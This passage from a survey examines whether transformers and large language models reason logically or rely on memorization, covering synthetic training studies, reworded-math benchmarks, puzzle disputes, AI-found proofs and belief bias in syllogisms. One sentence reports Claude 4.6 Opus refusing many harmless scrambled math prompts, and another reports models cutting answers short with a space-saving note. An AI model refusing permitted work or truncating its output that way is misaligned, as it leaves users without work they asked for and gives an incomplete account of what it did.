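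With 2,000 training graphs, a 12-layer network answered more than 95% of the missing-direction questions but almost none of the questions about strangers. Neither training for longer nor describing each graph in up to 100 different ways made a difference, but training on more graphs did. For inverse relations, accuracy on completing sentences about strangers rose from near zero at 2,000 graphs to 18% at 5,000 and 95% at 10,000. Accuracy on full questions about strangers began to rise steeply at around 20,000 graphs and reached about 85%.

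The high score on missing directions at 2,000 graphs probably overstates what that network had learned. The text gives A and then B, and the question "Who is the son of A?" also gives A and asks for B. A network could answer by recalling whose name came after A's, without connecting "son" with "father". Accuracy was far lower when the questions gave B and asked for A.

Accuracy on the missing-direction questions fell as the number of graphs grew, to below 5% at 200,000 graphs. To answer these questions, the network has to store which people the one-sided descriptions mentioned, and every additional training graph adds three more names while the network's size stays fixed. The drop came from this limit on storage, not from unlearning the relation. Zhu and colleagues found that adding layers restored much of the lost accuracy, which supports this explanation. Questions about strangers don't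 require this storage, because the prompt contains both names.

Training on many graphs was not enough by itself. Each version of a description uses one of four wordings for each fact ("is the husband of", "serves as the husband of" and so on) and shuffles the sentences. The table shows the percentage of completions about strangers that were correct after the networks trained on 10,000 graphs.

| Versions of each description | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
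|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

A network that reads only one version of a description can memorize it word for word. Across ten versions, the wording and order change but the relation stays the same, so learning the relation helps more. Ten versions also contain ten times as much text, but the researchers generally trained each network for the number of passes that gave its best score, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

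Broad pretraining did not remove the threshold. The ordinary pre-trained GPT-2 completed 6% of the inverse sentences correctly before reading any family graphs, 38% after 30,000 and 99% after 50,000. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes something similar in small networks trained on a mixture of ordinary text and examples of comparing countries by facts such as area. The networks never developed the correct method when these examples made up 0.01% of the data, but developed it within the first 1,000 training steps when they made up 1%.

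### How much of a rule the networks learned

The completion test has a weakness, which Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Each prompt contains only two people's names, and the right answer is always the first. A network could therefore get full marks by copying that name, without distinguishing "father" from "friend". The skill that appears so abruptly may be a general ability to copy the right name from the prompt.

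In a harder test, the network had to combine two facts, that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, to conclude that A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 graphs and 47.6% with 100,000. Zhu and colleagues interpret this jump as the same abrupt emergence. But a network that had only learned to pick one of the other two people in the prompt would also score about 50%, so the result is weak evidence that the network learned the rule.

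Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) controlled for copying much more carefully in *In-Context Algebra*. Their networks learned about groups, which are sets of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, like adding hours on a clock. Each training sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "dc = c", written with 16 symbols whose meanings changed at random from one sequence to the next. The network could not store anything useful about "d" in general, so it had to work out from the sequence itself that "d" leaves other elements unchanged, and then that "dp" must be "p".

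The networks could have copied many of the answers, because the same fact, or a version with its two terms swapped, appeared earlier in the sequence. The researchers therefore built test sequences without any such facts. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The networks also did well on groups that the training data left out. So at least in this setting, the abrupt rise in accuracy on unfamiliar symbols was not due to copying alone.

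The networks were weaker at chaining several facts together, the skill that most resembles deduction. They scored about 60% on sequences that required this, compared with 92% or more on sequences they could solve by spotting the element that changes nothing or by eliminating impossible answers.

### A theorem about abstract symbols

Zhu and colleagues gave each person in the family graphs a first, middle and last name from three lists of 100, so even when a full name was new to a network, it had seen each part many times. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) asked the harder question of what happens with symbols that never occur in training.

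One set of tasks is defined by templates, which are strings with placeholders. In the simplest task, strings that match αα have the label +1 and strings that match αβ have the label −1, so the network must tell whether two symbols are the same. It might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then be tested on CC and CD, which contain only symbols it has not seen.

The theorem says that a transformer can learn any task of this kind, provided that no string fits two templates and that the training data are large and varied enough. Let *n* be the number of training examples and ρ a measure of their variety. Then for any string that fits one of the templates, whatever symbols it contains,

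|network's output − correct label| ≤ *C*√(ln(1/δ) / *n*) + *C*√(1/ρ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−*cn*). The constants *C* and *c* depend on the task but not on the amount of data.

ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all symbols and templates, that a symbol appears in an example of a template. If every example uses two symbols picked at random from 1,000, each symbol appears in one example in 500, so ρ is 500. Adding examples with the same 1,000 symbols shrinks only the first term of the bound. Halving the second term requires four times as many symbols. This fits the experiments with family graphs, where repeating the same graphs in new words had no effect until the data included enough different people.

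Transformers succeed because of attention. A fully connected network, an older design without attention, in effect compares strings position by position. Compared this way, AA has nothing in common with either BB or BC, so the network has no basis for grouping AA with BB. Attention also compares the symbols within a string. The two symbols match in AA and BB but not in BC, and renaming the symbols doesn't change this pattern. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols however many examples they get. In 1998 Marcus had argued that neural networks do not learn abstract relations. The proofs support his claim for fully connected networks but contradict it for transformers.

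The theorem covers a simplified case, a very wide one-layer transformer in which training adjusts only the final weights. It also doesn't give the size of *C*, so nobody can use it to calculate how many symbols a real model needs. But more realistic experiments support a similar conclusion. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 while varying the number of examples, symbols and rules, and how consistently each symbol played the same role. It concludes that the diversity of the data drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms.

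The task is harder when the answer is a new symbol. In the simplest case, the network learns to repeat its input by training on A → A and B → B, then has to answer D with D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that when a transformer's internal vectors have more dimensions, early training improves its performance on D less and less. Training on A and B adjusts the weights only along the directions of the vectors for A and B, and with many dimensions the vector for D is almost perpendicular to both. Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes this by letting the head pass its input through unchanged.

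### Why unseen symbols become hard to tell apart

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) tested deduction with unknown tokens. They generated problems much as the rules-first generator does, with up to 20 predicates and 40 rules, and trained a 10-layer transformer to write out each round of forward chaining before its answer. The vocabulary included 100 tokens that never appeared in training. At test time, these replaced either the query word alone or all the predicates in the problem.

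The standard transformer did well with familiar words but failed when a problem contained even one unknown token. For example, one problem gave the fact "enchanting" and the rules "If enchanting then X" and "If perfect then silly", where X was an unknown token, and asked whether X was true. In its written steps, the network wrote "If enchanting then perfect" and added "perfect" to its facts. It then wrote "If enchanting then ugliest" and added "ugliest", used the second rule to add "silly", and incorrectly answered no.

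Each of these steps has the correct logical form. The network got the answer wrong because it had learned never to produce X, so it put familiar words in its place. Someone who looked only at the final answer could easily conclude that the network had not learned the inference at all.

Making copying easier solves only part of the problem. Lazić and colleagues added attention heads that feed the vectors of input tokens directly into the output, a variant of the fix by Boix-Adserà and colleagues. The network could then handle one unknown token if the training words were varied enough. It still failed when all the predicates were unknown, because it could hardly distinguish them.

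To choose its next token, a transformer compares its final internal state with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Lazić and colleagues proved that the output vectors of unused tokens tend to converge. Let *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ be the vectors of two tokens that never occur as correct answers. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, changes the distance between them so that

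‖*W*ⱼ − *W*ᵢ‖ after the step ≤ (1 − λη + η*r*²*p*) × ‖*W*ⱼ − *W*ᵢ‖ before it.

Here η is the step size, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The network's final state has length at most *r*, and *p* is the highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example. Weight decay reduces the distance between the vectors by the fraction λη at each step. Only a difference in how the network treats the two tokens can push the vectors apart, and this increases the distance by at most the fraction η*r*²*p*. So the distance shrinks whenever *r*²*p* < λ. This condition holds once the network has learned that neither token ever comes up, because *p* is then close to zero. For example, if λ is 0.001, η is 0.1 and *p* is near zero, the distance shrinks by at least 0.01% per step, and less than 1% of it remains after 50,000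 steps.

The two vectors fade, but at each step the network also pushes them away from its current state, in nearly the same direction, which makes both tokens less likely. Their shared part can therefore survive while the difference between them disappears.

This proof covers plain gradient descent, but the networks in the experiments were trained with AdamW, a more elaborate method. Their unused tokens still ended up with nearly identical vectors, even without weight decay if the network normalized its final state. The lemma predicts no shrinking in that case, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

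### What restores the missing ability

If the vectors are the problem, keeping them distinct should help even if the logic in the training data stays the same. Lazić and colleagues tested this by freezing all the token vectors at their random starting values or replacing them with new random ones every 100 steps. They also varied the number of different predicates in training from 150 to 9,600.

| Change | Result on unknown tokens |
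|---|---|
| None | Fails with one or more |
| Copying heads only | Works for a single unknown token but lasts only with 9,600 training predicates; fails when all are unknown |
| Frozen vectors | Works, and works better or with fewer training predicates when combined with copying heads |
| Vectors reset throughout training | Works with enough training predicates, copying heads or both |
| Vectors reset for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails without copying heads; with them, works except with 150 training predicates |

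In the last case, the vectors of the unused tokens became very similar again once the resets stopped. Although similar vectors make the task harder, the networks with copying heads could still tell the tokens apart.

Small networks with frozen word vectors were considerably worse at predicting ordinary web text, though copying heads helped slightly. A model normally stores much of what it learns about a word in that word's vector, and freezing prevents this.

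The idea of using resets for this purpose comes from *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), which replaced words with random vectors to test whether a network could use sentence structure alone, as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug". Versions of BERT acquired this ability early in training and then lost it completely, probably because the vectors came to hold more information about each word and the network needed context less. In the logic experiments, networks with copying heads alone, trained with 600 or 2,400 predicates, also handled a new query word early in training but later stopped doing so.

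Anand and colleagues also fine-tuned the large version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, temporarily replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors. Afterwards, the model was much better at syllogisms whose subject was an unknown token, and about as good as before on familiar ones. Fine-tuning on the same text without the replacements did not produce this improvement. Since the fine-tuning method was not specific to syllogisms, the model could probably already make the inference and only needed to learn how to treat a meaningless token.

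Larger models show traces of the same problem. Google left 99 tokens in its Gemma 3 models unused for later applications. In the one-billion-weight model, the vectors for these tokens have an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular. The average for ordinary tokens is 0.09. In the 27-billion-weight model the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems and changed only the words used as predicates. The model reached 90% accuracy in about 500 steps with adjectives or letters, and in about 5,000 with the unused tokens. It had already been trained on adjectives and letters, which may also have helped, so similar vectors may not explain the whole difference.

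### New names made of familiar pieces

Users seldom give a model a token it has never seen, because almost any new name breaks down into familiar tokens. Lazić and colleagues also tested invented words made of several familiar tokens each. Their networks handled new words up to the longest length used in training but did worse when the words were even one token longer. Networks trained on words of up to two or three tokens tended to cut longer ones short. This could make two different predicates identical, another naming error that could be mistaken for a logical one.

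Training data can also teach a model to rely on names that should not matter. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, trained transformers to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A standard network got 95.6% right. The researchers then renamed the variables in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answers. This did not change the logic of any formula, but a network trained on the renamed data scored 41.6%. Renaming the variables at random during training brought the score back up to 93.9%.

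Işık and Li designed a transformer for which names provably make no difference. It processes one copy of the problem for each variable. Each copy marks its own variable as "this one" and all the others as "another one", and the same weights handle every copy, so new names can only change the order of the copies. Trained on the renamed data, it scored 98.0%. The computation required rises with the number of variables, which makes the design impractical for a program or proof with hundreds of them.

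They also gave the formulas to GPT-5.2, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, which got 99.7% right. For formulas with five variables, almost every renaming changed its solution, even after the researchers translated the names back. A formula can have many solutions, so the names affected which one GPT-5.2 gave but rarely whether it was correct.

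## Large models on reworded problems and on new mathematical proofs

Researchers could test the small models cleanly because they had made all the training data themselves. Hardly anyone outside the company that develops a large model knows what text it was trained on, so outsiders test it differently. They take a problem that may have been in its training data, change the names, numbers or irrelevant details but keep the logic the same, and measure how far accuracy falls.

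### One problem in three versions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this design to GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only basic arithmetic. The table adapts one of their examples.

| Version | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | On Friday Oliver picks 44 kiwis. On Saturday he picks 58, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
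| New names and numbers | On Monday Leila picks 37 lemons. On Tuesday she picks 62, and on Wednesday twice as many as on Monday. How many does she have? | 37 + 62 + 74 = 173 |
| Irrelevant detail | The plain version, plus the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |

If *a* is the first day's harvest and *b* the second's, the answer is always 3*a* + *b*. A model that had memorized "190" would fail the version with lemons. Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as a model would if it turned every number into an operation.

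A drop in accuracy shows that something besides the logic affects the answers, but not what it is. The original problem may have been in the training text, which inflates the score on the original problem even if the model also knows the method. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, or the extra remark may change how a sensible reader interprets the question. If the test has few problems, the drop may also be due to chance. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that studies of this kind do not show where in the model the failure occurs.

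### The 2024 results and two reanalyses

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, in which each name or number is a slot with a list of allowed values. They generated 50 variants of each and gave them to 25 models. Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, although the difference was negligible for Llama3-8B and for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. Changing the numbers reduced performance more than changing the names.

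Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B. A model that solves each problem with 80% probability would show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets by chance alone. The variation therefore adds little evidence beyond the model's mistakes themselves, although Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragile reasoning.

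Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems had the largest effect. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. Showing the models eight solved variants of the same problem without the remark generally did not help, though a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

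Their figures for new names and numbers have not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the experiment with 20 of the models. Fifty variants of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so they are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. The researchers allowed for this by fitting, for each model,

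log-odds of a correct answer = α + β*V* + *u*ₜ,

where *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u*ₜ captures how easy template *t* is for the model. The effect of being a variant, β, differed significantly from zero in only eight of the 20 models. The variants also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals. Adding the size of the numbers to the equation removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

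The effect may still be real even though it misses significance, since most of the models tested in 2024 scored lower on the variants. But they were all tested on the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant remarks, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested their effect on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, which lowered accuracy about as much as the originals had. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was irrelevant and passed only 117. One rejected remark was that the same bags had held 8 kg each the season before, which leaves some doubt about which weight to use. On the 117 problems, accuracy fell by two points at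 most, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4o was the same version as in 2024, so improvements to the model cannot explain why its drop disappeared. Most of the original effect may have come from remarks that a careful reader would also have taken into account. However, a language model acting as judge might reject remarks that confuse language models even when they are unambiguous. Claude Opus, a more lenient judge, passed 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* also defends subtracting the small kiwis, arguing that nobody would mention them otherwise. That is harder to accept, because the question asks for the number of kiwis, which includes the small ones.

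### Searching for the hardest variants

Picking variants at random can miss the ones a model gets wrong. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, which is short for "logic-preserving difficulty scaling", describe a way to search for them. For each template, they first collect 200 correct solutions that the model has written to other variants. They average the network's internal state over each solution, in a layer about two thirds of the way through. The 200 averages have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. A new solution with average state *h* then receives the difficulty score

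*D* = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ).

A high score means the solution is unlike the model's usual correct ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong solution scored higher than a right one 80% of the time.

The search starts from one variant and replaces one name or number at a time. A quick estimate based on the problem's text narrows down the candidates, and the model tries to solve the remaining ones. The search then keeps the 16 with the highest scores and repeats the process. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B typically failed every variant the search had kept.

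Llama-3.2-3B scored 17.6% lower on all the variants tried during the search, including the easier ones, than on the original GSM8K problems. On the same number of random variants, it scored 9.7% lower. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B dropped 9.0% on the search variants and 2.2% on the random ones. Llama-3.1-70B held up best, dropping 2.3% on the search variants.

These figures are close to the worst case. The score depends on the model's own solution, so the search selects problems partly because the model made errors on them. It would find no errors in a model that always applied the method correctly, but a model that used the right method and got certain calculations wrong would still look fragile. In the examples that Mondorf and colleagues examined, solutions with middling scores mostly contained small arithmetic errors, and only those with high scores went seriously wrong.

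The difficult variants were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on variants it had got wrong and tested it on templates it had not trained on. Training on the easiest third of those variants raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 72.9%, while training on the hardest third raised it to 83.0%.

All seven models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones have done better, but unevenly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They spelled words backwards, interleaved two problems or wound the text through a grid, and told the models how to undo the change. Over 13 such changes, scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% and 47% for the smaller open models Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Claude 4.6 Opus's score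 fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Much of the open models' loss was probably due to difficulty unscrambling the letters rather than doing the mathematics, since they did fairly well when the changes left words intact.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found that the stronger of four models handled rewording, typing errors and new layouts well on ordinary school problems. (A later section covers reordered premises, which are a separate difficulty.) But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, it still looked like one with a numerical solution, and all four models tended to calculate an answer.

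### Puzzles a model has memorized

Nobody can be sure which GSM8K problems a model has already seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by generating puzzles and fine-tuning models on them. Everyone in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which.

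Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight, but then her claim would make Ben a knave. So Ben is lying, and Ann is a knight. If only Ben's claim changes, to "At least one of us is a knave", the answer reverses. If he were lying, both would be knights, but knights don't lie. So Ben is a knight, and Ann is a knave.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, usually on 1,000 puzzles of a given size. GPT-4o-mini came close to solving all its training puzzles with three or five people. The researchers then altered one claim in each puzzle, or part of one, so that the solution changed, and calculated a memorization score:

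(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

A model scores 0.5 if it solves 95 of 100 training puzzles but only 45 of them in both forms. Scores on training puzzles with eight people were also around 0.5. Changing the names or the wording usually reduced accuracy less than changing the logic. This is expected if models memorized answers, because a memorized answer stays correct when only the words change.

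The same training also improved performance on new puzzles. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved almost no puzzles with eight people. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of new ones, where a random guess would be right once in 256 attempts. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too. Llama3-8B memorized more puzzles as training went on, but of the puzzles it solved, it could also solve a growing share when they were altered.

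These findings are compatible. An altered puzzle is in effect a new puzzle, so a model that can solve about half of all new puzzles should fail about half of the altered ones. The models had apparently learned a partial skill and also memorized some answers. Failure on an altered problem is therefore good evidence that a model memorized the original, but not that it can only memorize. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles without this fine-tuning, while the best of the other models solved 11%. Other researchers have since used rewards to train models on such puzzles, as a later section discusses.

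### The dispute over long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length the researchers could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, nearly always succeeded with five disks, which take 31 moves. But the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they started to write shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly changed the results. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

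Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, the latter above the 64,000-token limit. Models also sometimes cut a list short, with a note that this was to save space.

Another puzzle, River Crossing, was impossible in its larger versions. In it, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a boat with *k* places, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a solution exists only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. Six pairs therefore cannot cross in a boat with three places, but the original study counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints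 the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen said the trials were too few to be conclusive.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. Their remaining results still support their case. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, far below any limit on length, and an attempt to shorten the output would not explain an illegal move. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, yet most of the models failed at that size. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have contained few examples.

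Lawsen's programming test measures a different ability from carrying out the moves. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is short and, as Shojaee and colleagues note, probably in the training data. A model can reproduce it from memory and still be unable to follow it for 255 moves.

The model must have made more errors per move as the tower grew. If every move had the same chance of error, a first error around move 40 would mean that the model completed a 31-move puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed it. The model may have relied on familiar small cases, or more disks may be harder to keep track of. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

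### Proofs that nobody had written before

All these puzzles have known solutions, but in the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

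*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23. The statement, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Written out in full, both have *n*! terms for a table with *n* rows. The minus signs allow a much faster method for the determinant, in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a power of *n*. The proofs show that the permanent has no such method.

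All three proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step against fixed rules of inference. The small models' shortcuts could not pass this check, because a model that guesses by counting rules may get the right answer but produces no derivation, and Lean rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. The systems also could not have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them before. Parts of the proofs may follow known arguments, but AI systems can evidently produce long chains of valid steps to results that were in no training text. The letter-string networks of Zhao and colleagues could not combine two familiar operations in a new order, but that weakness does not extend to AI systems in general.

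However, a finished proof does not show how the system found it. Each step might come from a general rule of inference, one of many narrow heuristics, or the "approximate retrieval" that Kambhampati proposes. Every proof consists of a few basic forms of inference, so a system could build a new proof entirely from steps that resemble those in old proofs.

Search and checking may also explain much of the success. Suppose a model proposes a valid step 90% of the time and a proof needs 1,000 steps. Its chance of writing the whole proof without an error is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. If a checker rejects each invalid step and the model tries again, the model needs to propose only about 1,100 steps in total. The system must also be good at choosing useful steps, because most valid steps don't help complete the proof.

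We can't infer from the proofs how reliable these systems are on ordinary problems. A published proof is the best of all the system's attempts, while a test on reworded problems counts every attempt, and Mondorf and colleagues search for the worst. The same system could do very well by one measure and poorly by another. GPT-5.5, for example, was unreliable on the deep Prolog problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues.

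## Large models given rules that contradict what they have learned

A model can still answer a reworded problem correctly by relying on patterns from its training text instead of logic. A more direct test gives the model premises or rules that lead to one answer, using content for which its training text suggests another. The model's answer is then evidence of whether it followed the stated premises or the learned patterns.

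### A valid argument for a false conclusion

Many of these tests use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises that relate three terms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk.

The argument is valid even though its conclusion is false, because if all mammals walked and all whales were mammals, all whales would walk. A model that evaluates the argument by whether its conclusion is true will label it invalid.

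An invalid argument can also mislead by having a true conclusion: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises allow other things to need water too. The flaw is easier to see when the same form gives a false conclusion: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects.

| Argument | Answer from the logic | Answer from the conclusion's plausibility |
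|---|---|---|
| All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | Valid | Valid |
| All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk | Valid | Invalid |
| All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | Invalid | Valid |
| All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects | Invalid | Invalid |

Only the arguments about whales and roses distinguish the two methods. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias.

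### Errors that have nothing to do with belief

A model that rejects the argument about whales may be biased, or it may be bad at syllogisms. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) measured skill separately from bias by using terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They gave Google's PaLM 2 models all 64 possible pairs of premises and compared the results with answers from 139 people.

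Twenty-seven of the 64 pairs have a valid conclusion. People got about half of these right and the best model about 75%, but they shared some mistakes. For example, "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" together imply that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists. People reached this conclusion only 3% of the time, and PaLM 2 models of every size also did very badly on this form. Most people conclude instead that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker.

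For the other 37 pairs, the correct answer is that nothing follows, and the models almost never gave it. If all 64 pairs were counted, the best model would have scored only about one third. People also tended to avoid this answer, but much less than the models did.

A correct answer from a model of that period was weak evidence of correct reasoning. In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), annotators checked 300 written solutions to problems about coloured marbles. Half of the problems had a valid conclusion. Mistral-7B gave the right answer 55% of the time, but its reasoning was sound in only 25% of cases. Llama-2-7B was right 47% of the time and never reasoned soundly. The models used some of the same strategies as people, such as supposing that a marble is in the box and following the consequences. They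 never drew a diagram of the possibilities, the most common strategy among people, who had pen and paper.

### Belief bias in newer models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, including several reasoning models from 2025, on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 with ordinary terms and made three variants of each by replacing the terms with nonsense words such as "blargs", swapping the premises, or doing both. Among the best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google, judged 99.2% of the syllogisms correctly when logic and plausibility conflicted, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 98.4%. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% when the two agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted. The gap between these two conditions averaged 10.8 percentage points across the 14 models.

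That average probably exaggerates the effect of belief. Poddar and colleagues grouped nonsense conclusions with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agreeing" group were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in the "conflicting" group. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, even if belief had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next Instruct accepted too many arguments and, as this explanation predicts, scored higher on the conflicting group.

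Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite provides better evidence of belief bias. It had no strong tendency to accept or reject syllogisms, yet it scored 95.0% when logic and belief agreed and 82.5% when they conflicted. So the bias exists in some recent models, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests and has nearly vanished in the best ones.

Asking the models to think step by step made no clear difference to their accuracy. Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected more than half of the valid arguments even though it was trained to reason. A model can use its written steps merely to defend the plausible answer. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote out its reasoning, accepted an argument that no birds are cows, and called it "a classic example of a valid deductive argument". According to the premises, some mammals are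 not birds, which leaves open whether a bird could be a cow. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the source of such errors in the models' internal representations.

### Famous riddles without the trick

A habit can also be a memorized answer. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so nothing needs explaining because one night after Sunday is Monday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

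| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

The scoring was lenient and also accepted an answer in which a horse called Sunday leaves on a Monday, because it fits the facts. The altered riddles still ended with questions like "How is this possible?", which hint at a trick, but people who read the same words mostly answered literally.

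To test whether memorization caused the errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words in an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that memorized answers caused many of the errors. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still did well on the altered ones, so a model that has memorized an answer doesn't always use it.

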